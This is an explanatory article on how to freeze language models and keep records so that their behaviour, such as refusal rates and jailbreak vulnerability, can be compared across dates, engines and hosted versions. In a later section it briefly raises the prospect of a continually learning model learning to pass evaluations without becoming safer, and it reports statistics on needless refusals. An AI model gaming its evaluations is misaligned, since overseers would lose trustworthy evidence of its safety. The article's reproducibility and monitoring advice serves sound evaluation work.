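# Frozen Model States and Archived Records as Evidence of How AI Models Behave Over Time

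## What a frozen model and an archived record can each show

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their makers release new models every few months and adjust the services around them more often. Researchers, regulators and companies that build on these models therefore often need to know whether a model still behaves as it did at an earlier date, for example whether it refuses the same requests and makes the same mistakes. They can repeat an old test on a model they know is unchanged, or compare new results with stored records of old ones. How much either method can establish depends mostly on what people kept at the time.

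### What shapes an answer

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that its developers adjust during training. When a user sends a prompt (the text to which the model responds), the model uses its weights to compute a score for every token, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts again, until the answer is complete. Engineers call the drawing step sampling. The temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, the token's probability is

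$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Take just two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance; at 0.5 it has 88%, and at 2 only 62%. Since each token influences the ones after it, a single unlucky draw near the start ("Sorry" instead of "Sure") can change the whole answer. The same weights can refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. A tester can reduce this by lowering the temperature, but only where the provider offers the setting. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company's running list of changes for developers, its GPT-6 Astra model accepts no custom temperature.

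*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) lists several things besides the weights and the draw that affect what a user sees. They include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), tools such as web search, whose results change from day to day, guardrail software that screens prompts and responses, the hardware, and memory features that carry facts about a user from chat to chat. A model's configuration is everything that shapes an answer: weights, system prompt, settings, tools, filters, serving software and hardware. Two people who type the same question into a model with the same name may well be using different configurations.

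A model's configuration can reverse a comparison. In June 2026 Anthropic published safety tests of Claude Sonnet 5, run with and without the system prompt of its claude.ai chat service. Without the system prompt, Sonnet 5 responded harmlessly to 96.65% of harmful requests, about a point below its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, at 97.71%. With a system prompt, Sonnet 5 reached 99.20%, about a point above Sonnet 4.6 at 98.29%. Sonnet 5 also refused more acceptable questions with the system prompt than without it, 1.54% against 0.59%. So whether the newer model is safer depends on the configuration. Filters can make an even bigger difference. On CyberGym, a benchmark that asks a model to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Sonnet 5 succeeded on 52.7% of tasks with Anthropic's safeguards off and on none with the default safeguards on.

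One product name can cover several sets of weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document published at launch, describes GPT-5 as a group of models behind a router, software that picks a model for each question. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models, so the same question may go to a different model a month later.

### Stored weights and rented names

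Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough storage can save a copy that will stay the same whatever the developer does later. OpenAI treats this as a risk of its open-weight gpt-oss models because it cannot add protections or revoke access after release. But it is an advantage for someone who hopes to test an old model in five years. The download does not include the whole configuration, and OpenAI warns that developers may need to add their own safeguards to match those in its hosted service.

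A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's computers. Users' software requests the model by a name, called an identifier, and the provider decides which model that identifier refers to. An alias is an identifier that the provider may point at newer models over time. OpenAI updated the model behind its alias chat-latest on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so a tester who sent it the same prompts in September, late October and late November would have tested three different versions.

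A dated snapshot is an identifier that the provider presents as one fixed model version, for example claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Some fixed versions have no date in their identifiers. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates with its 4.6 generation, and that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version even though it looks like an alias. The similar name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias. Anthropic used to offer aliases ending in "-latest", which were easier to recognize. A version number in a product's name doesn't guarantee a fixed model. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 without changing its name. A tester therefore has to look up what each provider promises for each name.

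Anthropic's promise that the weights behind a model ID never change does not cover the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them, which the company says can change. If a user notices an unexpected difference under a stable ID, Anthropic considers an update to one of these the most likely cause. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, without changing either model's name. It advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. This was good advice, because anyone who tested GPT-6 Sol on images at its release on 22 September and again after the fix three days later could have mistaken the repair for a new model. Researchers who compared ChatGPT's answers in March and June 2023 had already encountered the general problem.

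Outsiders mostly have to take all this on trust. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined the public documentation of 13 providers for an unbroken link between a published safety evaluation and the system that users reach. That link would need a versioned record of the evaluated model, a visible identifier for the version in service, and an account of which changes trigger a new evaluation. No provider's public documentation had all three. A provider may keep much better records internally, but an outside tester cannot use those.

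Hosted models also become unavailable. Once OpenAI moves a model to "shutdown", the model accepts no more requests through the standard interface. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes a notice that gives 10 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5, sixteen months after its release. The customer uses the matching snapshot of GPT-5 mini and asks whether the undated gpt-5-mini alias will also be shut down.

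### Re-running and re-reading

A frozen state is a saved copy of a model's weights together with everything a tester needs to run it again unchanged. The literature has no settled definition of "freeze state", and people often use "frozen" more loosely. For example, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes freezing as a routine step in which developers fix a model's weights after training, before they evaluate and deploy it. A model frozen in this sense does not learn from its users, but there may be no copy of it left after it is retired.

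The looser sense still matters because a saved copy can only represent the model people used if that model was not changing while they used it. Memory features and document retrieval add text for the model to read without changing its weights. But if continual learning changed the weights as a model served users, after a few months no single copy would represent what those users had encountered. According to the Oxford post, this kind of learning had not arrived at scale for the most capable models as of January 2026. But in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues count memory, and even what a model picks up within a single conversation, as forms of continual learning already in wide use. They object to treating such systems as frozen artefacts that evaluators can assess once, at release. A tester can accept both positions, but if a system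 has a memory, its contents are part of the configuration and the frozen state has to include them.

An archived record is stored evidence of past behaviour or circumstances, such as prompts, outputs, scores, logs and provider documents. For example, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) released 12 models' answers to more than 12,000 election questions, collected almost daily over about four months. Other researchers can reread those answers, count things that nobody counted the first time, or regrade the answers by a stricter standard.

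Researchers cannot add a question to an archived record. Metaxa and Engler point out that they cannot learn afterwards how a model would have answered a question nobody asked it at the time. This is their main argument for monitoring projects that query models every week. A frozen state avoids the problem because researchers can still question it. Suppose that in 2028 doctors begin to suspect that a popular model of 2025 gave dangerous advice about a drug. Someone with a frozen state of the model could ask it about the drug a thousand times, in whatever wording the doctors like, while someone with an archive could only search the answers already recorded.

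An archived record can preserve parts of a past interaction that a frozen model cannot recover. Re-running the model draws new samples, so it does not bring back the answer a particular person received on a particular day. It also cannot restore that day's search results, or a filter the provider has since discarded, unless somebody saved them. For example, archived answers are direct evidence of what a chatbot told voters in October 2024, while a saved copy of the weights can only indicate what it was likely to tell them.

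### A refusal test in 2025 and again in 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 would go along with harmful requests, using tens of thousands of prompts in several languages and an automatic grader to judge the responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports that 98.43% of the responses were harmless. Thirteen months later Anthropic reported 97.46% for a later Opus model, Claude Opus 4.8. The lower figure could mean that the Opus models have become a little more willing to help with harmful requests.

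| Test | Model | Harmless responses | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 98.43% (± 0.30) | Several |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% (± 0.43) | English |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% (± 0.29) | English |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% (± 0.13) | Seven |

A reader who has only the published scores in the first and last rows cannot tell whether the models or the test changed. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) shows Opus 4 scoring 1.16 points lower in August than in May, after Anthropic had added policy areas to the test, replaced a small share of the prompts, and run this round in English only. That drop is larger than the 0.97 points between Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.8 in June 2026, so changes to the test could account for the entire apparent decline, or could be hiding a larger one. The 2026 card warns that scores for older models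 differ from those in earlier cards because of routine updates to the tests. The rate of needless refusals rose fivefold, from 0.07% for Opus 4 to 0.35% for Opus 4.8, but that comparison has the same weakness. A published score may not even describe the product in use at the time. OpenAI cautioned in the system card for its o1 models that the production version might perform slightly differently, depending on system updates, final parameters and the system prompt.

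Now suppose that the tester no longer has Opus 4 but does have the 2025 prompts, every answer, the settings and the grader's instructions. The tester can send the old prompts to Opus 4.8 under the old settings and have a single grader mark both sets of answers. If Opus 4.8 still does worse, by more than chance would explain, new prompts or grading can't be the reason. The tester can then fairly say only that the answers to these prompts have become more harmful. The tester can't compare the models on prompts that Anthropic added later, because the archive has no Opus 4 answers to them. If the archive holds only one answer per prompt, the tester also can't measure how much Opus 4's answers varied from one try to the next. Any gap in the record of the configuration is permanent too, and it could matter, because extra safeguards alone moved Opus 4 from 98.43% to 98.76% in the May test.

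*The old model and its records.* If the tester also has a frozen state of Opus 4, they can run both models on both sets of prompts, in the same week and on the same software, as often as the budget allows. The records are still useful for checking the set-up. The tester should first give the old model the old prompts and compare its answers with the archived ones. If they differ by more than chance, something in the set-up has changed, and the tester should find it before attributing any difference to Opus 4.8. After that, the tester can add or remove a system prompt, try questions that nobody had thought of in 2025, and attribute whatever difference remains to the two models.

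Anthropic did part of this itself in August 2025. Because it still had Opus 4, it could run that model through the revised test, and it reported that Opus 4.1 had improved by 1.49 points, well outside the margins of error. Comparing Opus 4.1's new score of 98.76% with the 98.43% published for Opus 4 in May would have shown an improvement of only 0.33 points, with overlapping margins. Anthropic could not make the same kind of comparison for two models in the 2026 card, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had withdrawn them after an export control directive from the US government, so it left them out of its revised test on tracking and surveillance. Their older scores come from a version of that test that Anthropic has since substantially rewritten.

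A gap between two scores can come from the model, the test or noise, so a tester has to hold each one fixed or measure it. Holding the model fixed is hard even for its owner. OpenAI notes that when it compares GPT-5 with live models such as o3, it uses their latest versions, whose scores may differ from those at launch. Tests also become less useful as models improve. In the same document, OpenAI says it will soon stop publishing results on an older set of disallowed requests because recent models handle it almost perfectly. OpenAI also attributes some of the drops between GPT-4o and its successor to natural variation and accepts others as statistically significant, a distinction readers couldn't make from the scores alone. The following sections cover the model, the test and noise in the order a tester meets them. It is worth asking which change caused a difference only after dealing with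 all three.

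## Freezing a model whose weights you hold

The weight files take up most of the space in a frozen state. For example, 30 billion weights at 16 bits each take up about 60 gigabytes. The tester also has to save the software and data that turn the user's text into numbers, run the model's calculation on them, and turn the result back into text.

| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
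| Weight files, in the format the tester actually ran | A copy compressed to fewer bits per weight behaves slightly differently |
| A cryptographic hash of every file | Nobody can later detect a damaged or swapped file |
| The repository commit, an ID for one exact revision of the published files | The same model name may later lead to edited files |
| The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | The same text reaches the model as different tokens |
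| The chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends | The prompt lacks the markers the model learned in training |
| Generation settings, such as temperature, length limit, penalties and random seed | The software silently applies its own defaults |
| Numerical precision of the calculation | Rounding changes, and close calls between two tokens can go the other way |
| Inference software, with its version and options | Scores can move by several points |
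| A container image, which packages the software with the libraries it needs | Newer libraries calculate differently, or the old software won't install |
| The type and number of processors | The tester may be unable to reproduce exact outputs |

Small details, such as the default settings of the inference engine (the program that loads a model and generates text), can substantially change a model's test results. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared several engines running the same weights on the same graphics processor (GPU). On a set of school maths problems, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.47% with the reference engine and 61.87% with an engine called Ollama. Much of the gap came from two of Ollama's defaults. It added an extra token to the start of each prompt, even though the researchers had applied the chat template themselves, and it penalised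 repetition, which hurts a model that works through sums step by step. Removing the token raised the score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67. The model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, also varied by 8.9 points between engines.

The limit on answer length can distort scores even more. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same maths problems under two limits. It scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 51.55% with 256, because many answers stopped before they reached a result. A tester who restored the model with the shorter limit could easily conclude that it had lost nearly half its ability.

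Container images protect against changes in the software libraries underneath the engine. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, measured differences of 1–5% in a model's internal values between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs. He found no difference between 12.8 and 12.9 on the GPU he tested. A container does not include the GPU or its driver. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists both among the things that can change numerical results, so the tester has to record them separately.

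Few researchers have kept records this complete. Pape and his co-authors found 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had run language models locally. Of the 2,257 that released no code, only 36% named the engine. Another 1,778 released code but did not specify the software environment. Someone repeating one of those experiments may get the right weights and still not know how to run them.

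### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one bit anywhere in the 60 gigabytes gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a file's hash in 2028 matches the one recorded in 2025, the file has not changed.

A matching hash doesn't show where the file came from. If a tester downloads the wrong model and hashes it, later hashes of that file will still match. So the tester should compare the first hash with one the developer publishes, and should keep the list of hashes away from the files, since anyone who can replace a file may be able to replace a hash stored next to it.

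Model signing helps show where a model came from. The developer uses a private key to sign the list of hashes, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature is reliable evidence of origin only if the developer has kept the private key secure. It doesn't show that the model is safe or that the developer's hosted service runs the same files, which would require some form of attestation.

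A matching hash doesn't guarantee matching behaviour, because it covers only the file, not how the model is run. A mismatch can be harmless, since converting weights to another engine's file format changes the hash even when every number stays the same. It is best to keep the original files and give the converted copy its own hash.

### Three standards for a restoration

A restored model can match the original by three standards. Its files can be identical, which matching hashes confirm. It can produce the same text, token for token, from the same prompt. Or it can produce each possible answer with the same probability as before, although individual answers vary.

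Researchers can claim to have tested the old model only if their files are identical to the original's. Identical files are also enough to confirm that two laboratories hold the same weights. A test needs identical outputs when the exact words matter, such as when an investigator wants to know whether a disputed transcript could have come from a given model and set-up. For most other questions about behaviour, including refusal rates and accuracy, the same distribution of outputs is enough.

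*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives some reason for confidence in the weaker standard. The researchers ran a small model on two GPUs with the same requests and serving software. The tokens differed in about 58% of calls, but accuracy differed by at most one percentage point in every configuration, and all nine conclusions that the researchers recomputed held. The test covered only one model on two closely related GPUs, so it can't rule out larger effects with other models or hardware.

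Individual answers can also change while the average stays similar. Verma switched between two versions of the routine that computes attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The text changed on 55.1% of 256 maths prompts, while accuracy went from 90.2% to 92.6%, a difference of about six problems. Verma does not conclude that either version is better. A researcher who cares about one prompt, perhaps one on which a model once gave dangerous advice, can't rely on the average and should compare the probabilities for that prompt.

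It helps to say in advance which standard a frozen state meets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for its own experiments. The generated text should be identical on the same hardware. On a different GPU, the wording may change, but the measurements should stay within their margins of error.

### Why the same weights can give different text

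At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt still often gives different answers, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078125, so any result in between has to go to one or the other:

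$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 \rightarrow 1.0078125$$

$$(1 + 0.0016) + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1$$

In the first line, the sum of the two small numbers is just large enough to round the result up. In the second, each small number is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to 1. FP32, a 32-bit format, has much finer steps, so both orders give the same result.

A model performs enormous numbers of such additions for every token. GPUs split long sums into pieces, add the pieces in parallel and combine the results, so changing the split changes the order of addition. This usually doesn't affect the text, because the most probable token is well above the next. But Yuan and colleagues show a case where one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software picked "know" in the first and "have" in the second, and the rest of the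 text depended on that choice.

**Batch size.** Servers save time by processing several users' requests together, in a batch. GPU routines split their sums differently depending partly on the batch size, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant GPU routines, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

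Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads, which would let identical runs differ by chance. Thinking Machines Lab objects that the standard routines always give the same result for the same batch, and that only the batch varies. Cankaya's experiments mostly support the lab's view. With the hardware, software and batch size fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, whatever the other requests in the batch contained. The exceptions were some routines for weights compressed to integers, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive. A tester should therefore run the same prompts twice under the same conditions before blaming a difference on the restoration.

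**Hardware and precision.** Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. Because a standard deviation measures typical distance from the average, the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger than the "9% variation" that later papers often cite. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. In FP32, it was zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on the larger set.

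Splitting a model over more GPUs also changes the order of additions, because each GPU adds up its share before they combine the results. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, tried 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size with fixed random seeds. On competition problems, Qwen3-8B gave 12 different outputs per prompt. Batch-invariant routines reduced the average number of different outputs to 7.87, and also fixing the order of additions across GPUs reduced it to one.

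A tester who needs identical outputs can get them by accepting slower inference. The inference engine SGLang has a deterministic mode, which LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes as an extension of Thinking Machines Lab's work. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a measured loss of up to 52% of throughput in that mode, and the fix by Zhang and colleagues made responses 22–63% slower. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the engine's scheduler and its cache of earlier calculations also affect outputs, because they determine what the GPU routines receive. In Verma's tests, just switching on such a cache changed the text for 30–52% of prompts.

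Cankaya's alternative is to leave the ordinary software alone and record everything that affects the order of additions: the GPU model, the exact weights, the way the work is divided among GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. This works as long as no routine adds numbers in the order they arrive.

A slower engine is probably acceptable for a test that runs once a year. But a deterministic copy would give only one biography of Feynman, whereas users of the ordinary server could have received any of 80. To find out what users were likely to see, the tester needs repeated samples from something close to the original set-up.

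### Checking a restored model

A tester could check a restored model by drawing thousands of answers and comparing them with thousands of old ones, but token probabilities give a much more sensitive comparison. A model's probability of giving the answer *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>n</sub>* to a prompt *x* is the product of its token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

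If these match for every possible answer, the distribution of answers matches too. Nobody can check every answer, so the tester saves a set of reference prompts when freezing the model. The set should include long prompts and the kinds of prompt future tests will use. For each prompt, the tester stores the text, the exact tokens that reached the model, the answer, and the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position. The check then has four steps.

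1. Recompute the hashes of all the files.
2. Send the original text through the tokenizer and chat template, and compare the resulting tokens with the stored ones. They should match exactly. An extra start token like Ollama's shows up here if the tester looks at what the engine finally passes to the model.
3. Give the model each stored prompt followed by its stored answer, and read off the probability of every token in the answer. Engineers call this teacher forcing. It keeps one early flip from making the rest of the answer impossible to compare.
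4. Let the model answer the prompts freely. The third step can't reveal a wrong temperature or length limit, because it never asks the model to generate anything.

For the third step, the tester needs a single measure of how far the probabilities have moved. Pape and his co-authors use the root-mean-square difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\log p_t - \log p'_t\right)^2}$$

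Here *p<sub>t</sub>* is the stored probability and *p′<sub>t</sub>* the new one. A difference of 0.1 is enough to move a token from 50% to about 55%, which can change the most likely token when two are nearly tied. Most of the engines compared stayed below 0.01. If *d* is exactly zero, the restored model passes the strictest form of the check on these prompts. A small *d* is probably due to rounding. Since an average can hide a large change at a few positions, the tester should also look at the positions with the largest changes.

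There is no universal pass mark. The best way to set one is to vary the batch size and hardware while the original set-up still works, and measure how far the probabilities move when nothing important has changed. For example, in Verma's rerun control, repeating a test with the same attention routine changed the text on only 0.86% of prompts, so the 52–55% that changed with a different routine was clearly more than ordinary variation.

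If the model fails, the tester can first check weight compression and numerical precision, which had the largest effects in Cankaya's ranking of causes. The attention routine came next, then the GPU type, and batch size had one of the smaller effects. The errors were roughly additive, so correcting one mismatch should bring the probabilities closer even if others remain.

### What resists freezing

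A model that searches the live web depends on pages and rankings that the tester can't store in a container. The tester can save every query with its results and replay them later, but a single rounding difference can make the restored model word a query differently, and the new query will have no saved result. A private collection of saved pages with its own search engine can answer new queries, but its rankings won't match those of the live service. Either way, the test measures how the model behaves with a substitute for the live web.

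The container can include tools such as a calculator or a program that runs code, but for something like an airline's booking system, the tester has to build a simulation or replay old responses. Some chat templates also insert today's date into the prompt. The tester should fix it to the original date so that the restored model receives the same prompt as the old one.

User memory is easier to freeze. The tester can save a dated copy and reload it before each run, in case the model added to its memory during the previous run.

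A model whose weights change as it serves users is the hardest case. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. When it refuses a request, many users push back, and most of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to change it.

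No single copy can represent a model that keeps learning after deployment, so the obvious remedy is to save complete, dated copies as it changes. The Oxford post also proposes that developers log what a deployed model learns. A log would help explain a change, but it is a risky substitute for the weights. Cankaya notes that some training routines add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so replaying the same updates may not produce the same model. Deterministic versions of these routines exist, but they help only if the developer used them when the updates were first made.

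Testing can also change a model that is still learning. The Oxford post warns that such a model might learn to pass evaluations instead of becoming safer. A tester can avoid this by testing a saved copy with learning switched off.

The post also proposes setting a limit on how far a deployed model may move from the version that evaluators tested, and repeating the evaluation when the model crosses that limit. The comparison of log-probabilities above could be one way to measure this change. It would have to include prompts on dangerous subjects, because a model's answers to a few of those could change while the average across all prompts barely moved.

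### Keeping the copy usable

Libraries and archives, which have long experience of keeping digital files readable, recompute each file's hash on a schedule to find damage (a fixity check) and replace damaged files from a good copy. They keep several copies in different places so that a good one survives. For a frozen model, at least one copy should be under someone else's control, since a closed account or a mistaken deletion can remove every copy that one organisation holds.

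Archivists need to test restorations periodically, because fixity checks can't detect that the old engine no longer runs on any available machine. Someone other than the person who froze the model should restore it on a clean machine, using only what is in the archive, and run the full acceptance check. These tests tend to reveal missing passwords and undocumented settings while someone may still remember them.

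The original GPUs will eventually wear out. Before they do, the tester should restore the model on newer ones, run both machines on the same prompts, and save the new probabilities next to the old. Later testers can then tell how much of any difference came from the change of hardware.

Archivists call this migration. The alternative is emulation, in which software imitates the old machine. Cankaya built an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. In one test of an attention block from Qwen3-4B, it matched all 71 million intermediate values that he compared. He has not extended it to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most of the largest models are of this type. He designed the emulator for auditors who recheck small random samples of a company's computations. Testers could most realistically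 use it to confirm a few old answers exactly after the last machine that could produce them is gone.

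## Keeping records of a model that only its provider holds

A tester who rents access to a model can't hash its weights or save the software that runs it. The tester sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program use the provider's model. The provider may not return token probabilities, which make it easy to check a restored model. OpenAI doesn't return them for GPT-6 Astra, for example. Without them, the remaining records are the requests, the answers and whatever the provider was telling its customers at the time. A tester can easily save these during the test but often can't recover them afterwards.

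### What to save with every call

A call is one request and its answer. The table gives a minimum record.

| Save with every call | What someone can check later |
|---|---|
| The identifier requested | Whether the tester asked for an alias or a fixed version |
| The model name in the response | Which version the provider reported using |
| The time, in UTC | Whether the call came before or after an announced change |
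| The full prompt as sent, with the system prompt, earlier turns, attachments and tool descriptions | Whether two tests really asked the same thing |
| Every parameter, with a note of those left blank | Whether a setting or a default changed |
| The complete raw response, including errors | Whether the model refused, a filter stepped in or the answer ran out of room, and how a different grader would score it |
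| The account, its plan and its memory settings | Whether the provider treated this user differently |
| The region and the company serving the model | Whether the answers came from a different deployment |

The model name in a request can differ from the one in the response. OpenAI routes requests for gpt-5.6 to gpt-5.6-sol, so a tester who saved only the requested name would later have to find out which model had handled the requests at the time. The returned name is also only the provider's label, and an outsider can't verify it.

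Test software usually builds its prompts from templates, filling in a question, some examples and perhaps the date. The tester should save the finished text, because a later reader can't be sure what the template produced. The provider may also add text that the tester never sees. The token count returned with each answer is a small clue to such changes. If an identical prompt uses more tokens a year later, the provider has probably changed the tokenizer or started adding text.

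Settings that the tester leaves blank belong in the record too. In May 2026, OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* listed a default reasoning effort of "none" for GPT-5.1 and "medium" for GPT-5. This setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. A tester who left it blank and moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have switched reasoning off just by changing the model's name.

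The raw response should include the reason the model stopped. OpenAI distinguishes an answer that ended naturally from one that hit the length limit and one from which a content filter removed something. An automatic grader might mark all three as bad answers. The grader can also hit its own token limit. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a long coding session shifts a model away from its usual assistant manner. For Claude Haiku 4.5, grades from one model showed a shift of 0.80 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while grades from GPT-5 showed a shift of 0.20 points in the opposite direction. GPT-5 had sometimes used up its token limit on reasoning before it finished a grade. With a higher limit and many more answers, the two sets of grades showed shifts of 0.90 and 0.82 in the same direction. Ding and colleagues attribute the original disagreement to the small sample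 as well as the cut-off grades. Saved stop reasons and token counts make cut-off grades easy to find.

The records also need to include failed and interrupted requests. While GPT-6 Astra works as an agent, OpenAI runs a separate check for misaligned behaviour that can stop a conversation for review. A later reader with only the transcript couldn't tell why it ended.

The tester should use a separate account with memory switched off, so that facts from earlier chats don't affect the answers. The tester should also record the processing region of each call, because since August 2026 OpenAI has let API customers choose a region for individual requests.

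Metaxa and Engler recommend sending each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. The tester should store each answer separately, since nobody can recover the spread of answers from their average.

### What to save with every wave

A wave is one complete run of a test on one date. For each wave, the tester should save the exact test code, so that a later reader can see how the answers were scored. The tester also needs to list the software versions, because even the library that sends the requests may have its own defaults and may retry failed requests without reporting it. The rest of the record consists of dated copies of the provider's documents: the changelog, the reference pages, the system card, any retirement notices and any published system prompts.

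Providers often edit their documentation pages in place. By November 2026, the entry on reasoning effort in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* no longer listed each model's default and instead referred readers to a separate guide. A copy of the page from May would be the best source for which default applied that month when the setting was left blank.

Sometimes the changelog is the only evidence that two calls differed. Until 30 July 2026, OpenAI's customers could pay for a service called Priority Processing by setting the service tier to "priority". OpenAI then replaced it with a faster service, Fast mode, and automatically moved requests with the old setting to the new service. Responses still give the tier as "priority", so the records of two calls to GPT-5.6 Sol, one on 20 July and one on 10 August, could show identical settings even though the calls used different services. Nothing in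 the changelog indicates that the change affected the answers, but a tester who found a difference between July and August would want to know about it.

According to Metaxa and Engler, companies are inconsistent about disclosing changes to their system prompts. Some, including Anthropic, publish the prompts for their chat products. Testers who work through the API supply their own system prompts, but the published ones let someone later approximate what users of the chat product saw. The prompt can matter a great deal, as it did for Claude Sonnet 5.

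Dated documents are especially useful when a change is brief. Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman project sends models the same questions every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, they measured more refusals from GPT-5 on prompts about abortion. A week later the rate was back to normal. They do not claim to know the cause, and anyone looking for it would need the announcements and system prompts from that week. A saved page with no relevant entry is also useful, as evidence that the provider announced nothing there at the time.

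A tester may have to convince other people that these copies are genuine. A hash alone doesn't show when someone made the copy. Ding and colleagues published hashes of their study's 15 planning documents, but they acknowledge that the hashes don't prove the plans came before the data, so readers have to rely on the dates written in the documents. A tester can get better evidence by giving the hash to an independent party on the day the copy is made, or by asking a public web archive to capture the page. Redaction can also make a document fail the hash check. Six of the 15 documents failed in the review copies because Ding and colleagues had replaced the author line. A tester who has to remove personal details should keep the original and hash both versions.

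### Good and incomplete dating in one study

The model table in Ding and colleagues' paper is better than most. It lists each model's exact identifier, the company that served it and the dates of collection, and the paper's text gives the time zone. The answers they collected from a larger set of coding sessions in July and September 2026 also have individual timestamps. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model the researchers ran themselves, they recorded the engine and its version, the GPUs, the numerical precision and the length limits.

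The answers from April and May have no individual timestamps, so a reader can date them only to windows of two to twelve days. This matters most for three Mistral models that the researchers requested through aliases ending in "-latest". If Mistral had moved one of these aliases partway through the window, nobody could tell from the dates which answers came before the change. The returned model names might have distinguished the versions, but the table lists only the names requested. Even for Qwen3-32B, whose files are published, the record is incomplete because the researchers did not note which revision they had downloaded.

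The researchers first tested DeepSeek V3 through Together AI, which had stopped offering it by the time they wanted to repeat part of the test. Because they had recorded which version of the weights Together AI was serving, they could request the same version through OpenRouter. They still list the change of host as a caveat, since an outsider can't check that two hosts run the same weights in the same way.

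### What a result is attached to

Good records describe what a model did on certain dates. Whether the result applies to whatever now answers to the same name is a separate matter. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give a formal account of when it does. In their terms, an identifier resolves to a configuration, much as a web address leads to a page. Let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the configuration that the identifier *i* reaches on the occasion *c*, where an occasion includes the time, the user and the region. The identifier has referential stability over a set of occasions *C* if it reaches the same configuration *s* every time:

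$$r(i;c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

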